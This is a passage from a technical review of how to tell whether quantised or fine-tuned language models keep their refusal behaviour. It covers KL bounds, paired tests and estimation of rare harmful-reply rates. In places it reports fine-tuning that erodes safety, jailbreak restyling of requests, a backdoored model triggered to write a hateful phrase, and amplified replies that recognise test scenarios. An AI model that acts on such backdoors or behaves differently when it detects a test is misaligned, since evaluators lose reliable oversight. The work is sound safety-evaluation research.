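where u is the list of weight changes and F is the *Fisher information matrix*. This matrix describes how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the log-probabilities of the original model's replies to the training prompts. The formula is the weight-level version of ½ Var_p(δ). Some combinations of changes hardly affect those replies, so F gives them almost no weight, and the model can move a long way in those directions at little cost.

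Suppose two numbers, u₁ and u₂, describe the whole weight change. The change raises the "comply" logit relative to "refuse" by u₁ on the training prompts and by u₁ + u₂ on all other prompts. The KL divergence on the training prompts is then about 0.045u₁², regardless of u₂. If u₁ is 0 and u₂ is 3, the divergence on those prompts is zero, but the probability of complying on the other prompts rises from 10% to 69%.

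Penalising distance from the starting weights instead treats all directions of weight change alike. Latif and colleagues combined such a penalty with *evolution strategies*, which try random weight changes and move the model towards those that score well. With the penalty, 9.9% of replies to harmful test prompts were unsafe, compared with 13.8% without it and 15.4% for the original model. This favours the penalty, although they trained only one model of each kind. The penalty does not guarantee a limit on harm, because that would require knowing how fast harm can change with the weights, which they did not estimate.

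### Where the divergence falls in a reply

Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a model that has begun to comply with a harmful request will continue much as it would have without safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. They computed KL divergence token by token on the TeleHarm requests, comparing three telecom versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the base model, which had no safety training. The divergence was high in the first few tokens and then fell quickly. Because the base model is unsafe, high divergence is a sign that some safety training remains. Low divergence later in the reply means the telecom models continue much as the base model would.

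This pattern alone does not show that fine-tuning on telecom data degrades safety, although they call it token-level proof. If Qi and colleagues are right, a safety-trained model would show the same pattern before anyone fine-tuned it. The rise in harmful replies is much better evidence. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained original would also be easier to interpret, since high divergence in the opening tokens would then show that the refusals had changed.

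Qi and colleagues proposed protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. According to *Shape it Up!*, their loss multiplies the usual training push on each token by

2 / (1 + exp(b g)),

where g is the logarithm of the token's new probability divided by its original one, and b sets the strength of the protection. For the second to fifth tokens, b is 2. Once such a token has become 2.7 times as likely as it was originally, training pushes it with only 24% of the usual force. After the fifth token b is 0.1, and the corresponding figure is 95%.

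When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on PureBad, the protection kept 51.5% of its AdvBench replies safe, compared with 3.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the protection failed when the harmful training replies began with a safe-sounding passage longer than five tokens. It also interfered with useful learning. After training on a mixture of school mathematics, harmful examples and safe examples, the protected model solved 8.0% of GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 35.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture.

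Zhang and colleagues argue that the parts of a training example that weaken safety often lie beyond its first ten tokens. They compared their scoring method with one that examines only the first ten. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on the 1,000 examples that each method rated most dangerous in Alpaca, another instruction dataset. The model gave harmful replies to 47.0% of DirectHarm4 requests after training on the examples selected by their method, and 28.5% after training on those selected by the other. The two methods differ in several other ways, so this is weak evidence about token position. The result is also compatible with Qi and colleagues' claim, because the later part of a training reply can change weights that affect the opening of a reply to a different prompt.

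If refusal depends on the opening of a reply, averaging the divergence over a long reply can hide a large change there, as in the earlier 100-token example. Lowering the probability of "refuse" on the first token from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 1.76 nats on that token, but only 0.0023 nats per token over a 750-token reply. Averaging over many replies can make the change even harder to detect. The penalty that Latif and colleagues used weights every token in a batch equally, so a 30-token refusal counts 2% as much as a 1,500-token answer.

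### A safety theorem based on KL divergence

*Shape it Up!* proposes a training method that decides token by token whether the model should imitate the data or stay close to the original. It uses a *guardrail model*, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, to read each training reply in steps of five tokens. If the guardrail gives the text so far a probability V of being safe, the loss for the latest five tokens is

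V × (ordinary training loss) + (1 − V) × λ × (KL divergence from the original),

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. The model therefore learns from the safe parts of a reply, while the KL penalty discourages it from changing on the unsafe parts.

The paper also proves a limit on the chance of a harmful reply:

harm of the new model ≤ harm of the original + √(2 KL) + the guardrail's miss rate.

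KL here is the reverse KL divergence of whole replies, averaged over the same prompts as the harm rates. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality and averaging over prompts, which give √(KL/2). The paper uses twice this value for convenience.

The last term is unnecessary, because the first two already limit the total harm. As defined, it can also make the theorem useless. The miss rate is the worst case over all harmful pieces of text, and the guardrail always gives the same text the same score, so the rate is 1 if the guardrail misses even one harmful piece. The guardrail in the main experiments missed 3% of the complete PureBad examples, so it almost certainly misses some shorter pieces too.

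Without that term, the inequality holds for any two models, however they were trained. The training method would have to make the KL divergence small. The paper tries to show that it does with a second inequality: KL is at most the training loss divided by the product of λ and the smallest value of 1 − V. But 1 − V is close to zero wherever the guardrail rates the text as almost certainly safe, so this limit can be large. For a 100-token reply with an ordinary loss of 0.5 nats per token and a V of 0.99 throughout, the limit is about 10,000 nats.

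The argument also has a gap, because its second inequality treats two different KL divergences as equal. The training loss measures divergence along the replies in the user's dataset, while the theorem requires it along the fine-tuned model's own replies to the test prompts. So anyone using the theorem has to measure the divergence separately, on replies sampled from the fine-tuned model.

The table shows how small that measurement has to be. The second column assumes replies of 200 tokens.

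| KL over the whole reply | KL per token | Allowed rise in harm, √(2 KL) | Allowed rise in harm, √(KL/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000005 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 14 points | 7.1 points |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 45 points | 22 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 100 points | 50 points |
| 2 | 0.01 | no limit | 100 points |

Ordinary fine-tuning is far outside this range. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained versions of the chat model Mistral in 48 ways, varying the data, learning rate, number of passes through the data and use of LoRA. Most of the resulting models had a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, or 4 to 60 nats over 200 tokens.

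The experimental results in *Shape it Up!* are much stronger than its theorem. The next table shows the share of replies that GPT-4o judged safe after Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on PureBad. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests.

| Training method | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Protection of the first five tokens | 35.8% | 51.5% |
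| Removal of examples the guardrail flags | 56.4% | 79.2% |
| New method | 72.1% | 89.4% |

On AdvBench, the new method reduced the share of safe replies by 0.8 percentage points. Even the tighter version of the theorem could guarantee a drop this small only if the KL divergence were at most about 0.0001 nats per reply. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from these tests, and the theorem adds little to it.

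A stronger KL penalty did not always make the model safer. In a test with mostly harmless data, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the share of safe AdvBench replies from 94.0% to 95.0%, but raising it to 2 lowered the share to 82.1%, below the original model's 90.2%. The paper attributes the drop to excessive regularisation but does not explain how a stronger penalty for diverging from the original model could make a model less safe than the original.

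### Training and deployment contexts

During GRPO training, Latif and colleagues measured KL divergence only with the system prompt that asks the model to refuse harmful requests. They left that prompt out of the final test because people who download an open model may not use it.

The average penalty they recorded stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but the replies had 750 to 790 tokens, so the total could reach 1.5 nats per reply. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the harm rate to change by up to 87 percentage points, even with the system prompt in place. The recorded average is also a biased estimate of KL divergence, because they sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation but computed the penalty from the model's full probabilities at temperature 1.

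Without the system prompt, even this weak guarantee no longer holds, but its absence did not lead to harm in the experiment. In plain chat, 15.2% of the GRPO model's replies were unsafe, compared with 15.4% of the original's. The average score on validation prompts, which included the system prompt, rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, but the test without the system prompt did not detect the intended improvement. The two evaluations also used different requests and decoding settings, so the missing system prompt may not be the only reason for the difference.

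A change of context can affect safety even when the weights stay the same. The Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Switching reasoning on in the 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. Because the weights are identical, the KL divergence is zero in any given context, but with reasoning on, the final answer has a different context that includes the written reasoning.

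The wording of a harmful request can greatly affect whether a model fulfills it. Latif and colleagues rewrote a set of harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. A fine-tuned model could stay very close to its original on the unmodified requests and differ greatly on the restyled ones. Fine-tuning can also affect behavior unrelated to the training task. *Shape it Up!* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code damaged its safety more generally. A penalty computed only on coding prompts would not limit that damage on other prompts.

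### When less divergence is not safer

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model's behaviour, including its unsafe replies. In the test by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe replies 15.4% of the time, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built from. A version with zero divergence from VibeThinker would keep the 15.4% rate, so any improvement requires some divergence.

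The problem is greater when the reference model has lost most of its safety training. Djuhera and colleagues tested a published telecom model. Its developers had continued training Llama-3-8B on technical documents and then taught it to follow instructions, without safety examples. The telecom model gave harmful replies to 78.2% of the requests in the DirectHarm test, compared with 12.2% for the ordinary chat version. Further training that included 2,500 safety examples reduced the rate to 15.5%. Someone who used the telecom model as the reference and rejected every version that diverged from it would have rejected the safer version.

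Safety training is itself a move away from an earlier model, and the size of that move can affect how well safety survives later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a variant of GRPO that looks for a model whose neighbours also behave well. For each candidate, it considers all models within a KL divergence of ρ and tries to make the worst average reward among them as high as possible. For small ρ, that worst case is approximately

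average reward − √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the reward.

A model with consistently good replies therefore has more protection than one whose average is good despite a few very bad replies. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and ρ = 0.3, the reward could fall by about 0.054. Halving the standard deviation would halve the possible loss. In practice, the method gives extra weight to the worst replies it samples for each prompt.

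The formula does not guarantee safety after real fine-tuning. Its ρ is the divergence over whole replies, but Sabbaghi and colleagues choose their settings using measured per-token values between 0.02 and 0.3. Over 100 tokens, these add up to between 2 and 30 nats. The evidence that the method works comes from experiments.

In one of these, they varied the KL penalty during safety training. Among settings that kept the model helpful and its outputs varied, the models that had moved further from where they were before safety training stayed safer after later fine-tuning. The proposed explanation is that a tight penalty leaves the method too few models to choose from. They tested this only with their own method, so it may not apply to other kinds of safety training. Models became less safe when they moved further from the safety-trained model during later fine-tuning.

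KL divergence was a useful predictor of safety after fine-tuning. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on school mathematics, safety scores fell as the divergence per token grew. Larger models kept higher safety scores at the same divergence. Helpfulness collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token, which the researchers interpret as overfitting.

The relationship between divergence and safety depended on how the model had been trained to be safe. Across the 48 ways of fine-tuning Mistral, models from the new method had higher safety scores than models from ordinary GRPO at similar divergences. Learning less does not explain the difference, since after mathematics training the new method's model solved 56.2% of the GSM8K problems and the GRPO model solved 55.5%. A threshold on KL divergence that works for one safety-trained model may therefore be too loose for another.

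How the model is fine-tuned also matters. In a test on Alpaca, raising the learning rate tenfold slightly increased the divergence and slightly lowered the safety score, but greatly reduced helpfulness. Forgetting also affects abilities unrelated to safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained one model with GRPO and another with their own method, and both scored 73.0% on a mathematics test. After both were fine-tuned on programming, their mathematics scores fell to 42.3% for the GRPO model and 64.5% for the other, although they ended up about equally good at programming.

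## Deciding whether a changed model can replace the original

For most quantised and fine-tuned models, the bounds on harm are too loose to show whether the model is safe to release, so evaluators have to test its behaviour. Divergence mainly helps them find the prompts that most need testing. A sensible order is to write down which behaviour must not change, measure the noise floor, measure divergence on each slice, test the behaviour directly, and then accept, restrict or reject the changed model.

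### Setting the limit before testing

A limit might allow the changed model's compliance rate on a given set of harmful requests to exceed the original's by at most 5 percentage points. It should specify the requests, system prompt, decoding settings, reply length and judge, because all of these affect the measured rate. Harmless requests need a second limit, because a model that refused everything would pass the first. The original's own compliance rate on the harmful requests must also be acceptable, because the first limit only restricts how far the changed model can exceed it.

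The final test needs prompts that were not used to choose the model or the limit. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts that Kaya tried, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Effects that are noticed because they are large tend to be smaller when measured again.

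The next step is to compare the original with itself, using the restarts, batch sizes and engines of the real service. The differences between these runs are the noise floor. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, the effects of 4-bit quantization clearly exceeded this floor, but some effects of 8-bit quantization did not. A difference clearly above the floor is evidence that the new weights changed the outputs, while one within it means only that the comparison did not detect an effect.

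### Limits for each slice

Wu and Xu propose a *kernel contract*, a list of rules that a new version must satisfy before it replaces a reference version. Each rule specifies a measurement, a limit, the slices it covers and an action if the version fails. Hard rules must hold on every slice they cover, while soft rules allow a fixed share of prompts to exceed the limit. The system only logs minor failures. For more serious failures, it blocks the release or sends the affected slice to a more precise version, and for the most serious, it returns to the reference.

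Their contract for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct included these rules:

- On every slice, the 95th percentile of the largest logit change is at most 0.5.
- On every slice, at most 15% of prompts have an average absolute log-ratio |ln(p/q)| above 0.05, for tokens drawn from the new version.
- On every slice, the mean KL divergence is at most 0.002.
- The most likely token changes on at most 2% of all prompts.

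The table shows the share of prompts that exceeded the log-ratio limit. Low-margin prompts are those with a margin below 0.5.

| Version | All (500) | High-stakes topics (129) | Long prompts (79) | Low margin (62) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Release |
| BF16, vLLM, batches of 50 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 27.4% | Reroute slices |
| BF16, vLLM, one at a time | 11.2% | 13.2% | 10.1% | 32.3% | Reroute slices |
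| BF16 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 33.9% | Reroute slices |
| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 46.8% | 58.1% | 46.8% | 90.3% | Return to reference |
| BF16 with unfused attention | 57.2% | 68.2% | 64.6% | 93.5% | Return to reference |

All three ordinary BF16 versions would have passed this rule over the full set of prompts, but 27% to 34% of low-margin prompts exceeded the limit, about twice the share the rule allows. The two-token case explains why. If one token has probability p and the gap between the logits changes by a small amount Δ, the average absolute log-ratio is about 2p(1 − p)|Δ|. A change of about 0.1 in the gap is therefore enough to reach the limit of 0.05 at a near-tie, while a model that refuses with probability 0.9 reaches it at about 0.28.

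Some of these verdicts are uncertain because the slices are small. The 15.2% for long prompts is 12 out of 79, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 25%, and the version would have passed on that slice with 11. The low-margin failures are more certain, since even the smallest, 17 out of 62, has an interval of about 18% to 40%.

Passing such a contract shows that the outputs on the tested slices stayed close by the chosen measures, but it provides little evidence about refusal. Wu and Xu relate the 0.05 limit to the needs of reinforcement learning, and their high-stakes slice contains questions on topics such as medicine, law and finance rather than harmful requests. Their framework allows a rule on the refusal rate, but the contract they tested has none. A safety decision requires extra slices for harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and jailbreaks, with separate figures for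 the first few reply tokens. High divergence in these results is a reason to test more.

Offline prompts miss some conditions of real use, so Wu and Xu first copy live requests to the new version without showing users its replies. They then let it serve a small share of traffic, and finally all of it. They continue to send a sample of requests to the reference model.

### Testing refusal on paired prompts

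In a paired test, both models answer the same prompts and a judge labels every reply. Only the prompts where the two labels differ provide evidence of a shift. The *McNemar test*, which Kaya used, checks whether those prompts split between the two directions of change more unevenly than chance would explain.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

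n ≈ 7.8 × (share of prompts whose verdict differs) / (shift)².

If 10% of verdicts differ between the two models and the compliance rate shifts by 5 points, a paired comparison needs about 310 prompts. Around 31 verdicts would then differ, perhaps 23 towards compliance and 8 away from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Without pairing, detecting a rise in compliance from 18% to 23% would take about 1,000 prompts for each model.

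| Share of verdicts that differ | Prompts for a 5-point shift | For a 2-point shift | For a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 18% | 560 | 3,500 | 14,000 |

The two rows match Kaya's forced-start results. The 8-bit version differed from the original on up to 10% of verdicts, and the 4-bit version differed on about 18% in two of the three models.

Finding no significant shift does not show that the models are equivalent. To show equivalence, Kaya required the 90% interval for the shift to lie between −5 and +5 points. After a forced start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B met this condition under the judge's labels (−3.0 to +3.0) but not under the hand labels (−9.1 to +10.7). If the true shift is zero, the test needs about 340 prompts for an 80% chance of passing when 10% of verdicts differ, and about 620 when 18% differ.

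Including an 8-bit version shows how many verdicts change under a very small perturbation. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed many verdicts without significantly shifting the overall rate, so individual changes in a 4-bit version are weak evidence of harm. If the 8-bit version also shifts the rate, it is worth checking the prompt template and serving software before attributing the shift to 4-bit rounding. When replies are sampled, a second run of the original is also a useful baseline. Two sampled runs of the same weights gave different verdicts on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The original and the 4-bit version differed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts, respectively.

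The judge needs checking too. Kaya hand-labelled every pair of replies where the judge's verdicts differed, plus random samples of the pairs where they agreed, and weighted the results to represent all the prompts. The judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while the weighted hand labels gave 38.3%. A successful paired test bounds the average shift only for one file, one kind of prompt and one way of labelling.

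### What a test without failures permits

Suppose none of n independent replies is harmful. If the true harm rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So 1,000 clean replies show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies. *The Noise Floor* gives an upper limit of 0.15% for zero events in 2,400, a little above 3/n, because it uses a two-sided interval.

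If neither model fails during testing, the test cannot show which one fails more often. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand replies from each model typically contained no insecure code, so the researchers needed a few hundred thousand replies in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the failure rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always zero and cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

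Testing one greedy reply per request can miss much more common failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then by sampling 10,000 replies to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
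|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model always refused. But if the judge errs equally often on every model, its errors can explain at most Olmo's 17.9%, so most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B would be real.

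### Amplifying the difference between the models

Sampling becomes more efficient if someone first exaggerates what changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this by sampling each token from

amplified logits = changed logits + α × (changed logits − original logits).

In the running example, the lead of "refuse" over "comply" falls from 2.2 to 1.2. With α = 1, it falls to 0.2, and the chance of complying rises from 23% to 45%.

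Goodfire fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, one reply in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 under amplification with α = 0.3. In a second experiment, a model had a *backdoor*, meaning it had been trained to write a hateful phrase whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, but amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. The method can also reveal a problem early in training. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 replies, but the amplified version complied in one reply in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied in one in 100.

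Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using the technique to compare that model with an earlier snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. Amplified replies more often identified a scenario as a test, and they were blunter. Anthropic took the bluntness as a sign that too much training against flattery could lead to rudeness. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies a similar contrast to find tokens too improbable to appear in ordinary sampling.

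Amplification shows which behaviours to look for, but Goodfire notes that it overstates how common they are. Finding nothing isn't proof of safety, because the result depends on the prompts and on α. The right α depends on the size of the logit change, and too large a value makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used α = 20 for the small changes early in OLMo's training. In a quantised model with rounding errors of about 1 in some logits, the same value could make meaningless tokens the most likely. Goodfire tested the method only on changes from training, so it is uncertain how well it works for rounding.

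### Estimating rare rates

*Importance sampling* estimates how often a model gives rare harmful replies by sampling from an unsafe version that gives them often. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the model of interest divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the model of interest, the estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions by altering a model's internal vectors and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000.

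The method fails if the unsafe version rarely produces the same harmful replies as the model of interest. Reichherzer and colleagues avoid some of this problem by extrapolating instead. Their path runs from the safer of two models, through the less safe one and beyond it, by amplifying the logit difference. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Sample replies at several amplification strengths and use their KL divergence, which needs no judge, to choose a strength at which failures should be common but not yet near 100%.
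2. Judge about 1,000 new replies at that strength and count the failures.
3. Calculate from the failures' token probabilities how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with amplification, then follow that slope back to both models.

Suppose each step beyond the less safe model multiplies the failure rate by 5, and 12% of replies fail at the fourth step. The estimate for the less safe model is then 12%/5⁴, or about 0.02%. Of 41 such estimates, for rates as low as about one in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. On longer pieces of code, the worst estimates were 8 times too low and 5 times too high. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low in one of those tasks, where the amplified version wrote none of the failing programs found by direct sampling.

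All 41 rates come from versions of Qwen3-8B completing short pieces of code, so they are not evidence about refusals or quantised models. Extrapolation also assumes the slope is constant over the whole extrapolated range. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates raise false alarms.

These estimates concern rare replies to known prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be when a service receives many more prompts than the test contained. They estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each test prompt and fit a curve to the ten highest chances. On that curve, the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's chance shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If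 the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, about a third of forecasts were too low. The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

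### Accepting, restricting or rejecting

A model that passes the direct tests can replace the original for the uses those tests covered. If it fails on one category of requests, a provider can send those requests to the original, as long as software can recognise them and the combined system passes the same tests. This is seldom possible when people download the model and run it on their own computers, so the choice then is usually to accept or reject the changed model.

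In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar rejected 14 of 45 quantised versions after testing safety directly and cross-checking different ways of labelling replies. The rejected versions included 9 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, but none of the 16 GGUF versions in the three most precise formats. Kadadekar still treats those formats as candidates for review rather than as safe by default.

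### A 4-bit model with low KL divergence

Suppose a company wants to replace a chat model with a 4-bit version. It keeps the earlier limit of a 5-point rise in compliance with harmful requests, and requires the whole 95% interval to be below that. On replies to ordinary prompts, sampled from the original at temperature 1, the mean forward KL is 0.005 nats per token. It is 0.001 between two runs of the original, so most of the divergence comes from the change in weights.

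By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is at most 0.05. The company can conclude that the two models choose tokens with similar probabilities on such text, and can reasonably expect benchmark scores to hold up. It cannot conclude much about harm, because none of the prompts it measured was a harmful request. Even on those prompts, the KL divergence adds up to 1 nat over 200 tokens, which allows the probability of any event to change by up to 71 percentage points.

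The company then measures KL divergence separately on 600 harmful requests. The mean over the first five reply tokens is 0.08, well above the overall average, so the changed model may refuse more or fewer of these requests. The company runs the paired test on the same requests, with an 8-bit version for comparison.

| Version | Verdicts that differ | Towards compliance | Away from compliance | Shift, with 95% interval |
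|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 40 | 21 | 19 | +0.3 points (−1.7 to +2.4) |
| 4 bits | 72 | 49 | 23 | +4.3 points (+1.6 to +7.1) |

The 4-bit version complies significantly more often, and the rise could be as large as 7 points, so it fails. The 8-bit version passes this test. The company could also try another 4-bit file, but it would need new requests for the final test, because using the same requests to choose the best of several files and to test it makes that file look safer than it is.

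Any version that passes still needs tests on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also needs a test that samples many replies at the temperature the service uses, and a search for rare changes with amplified logits. If none of 3,000 sampled replies to harmful requests is harmful, the harm rate on such requests is probably below 0.1%. A service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a month could still give up to about 100 harmful replies in that time.
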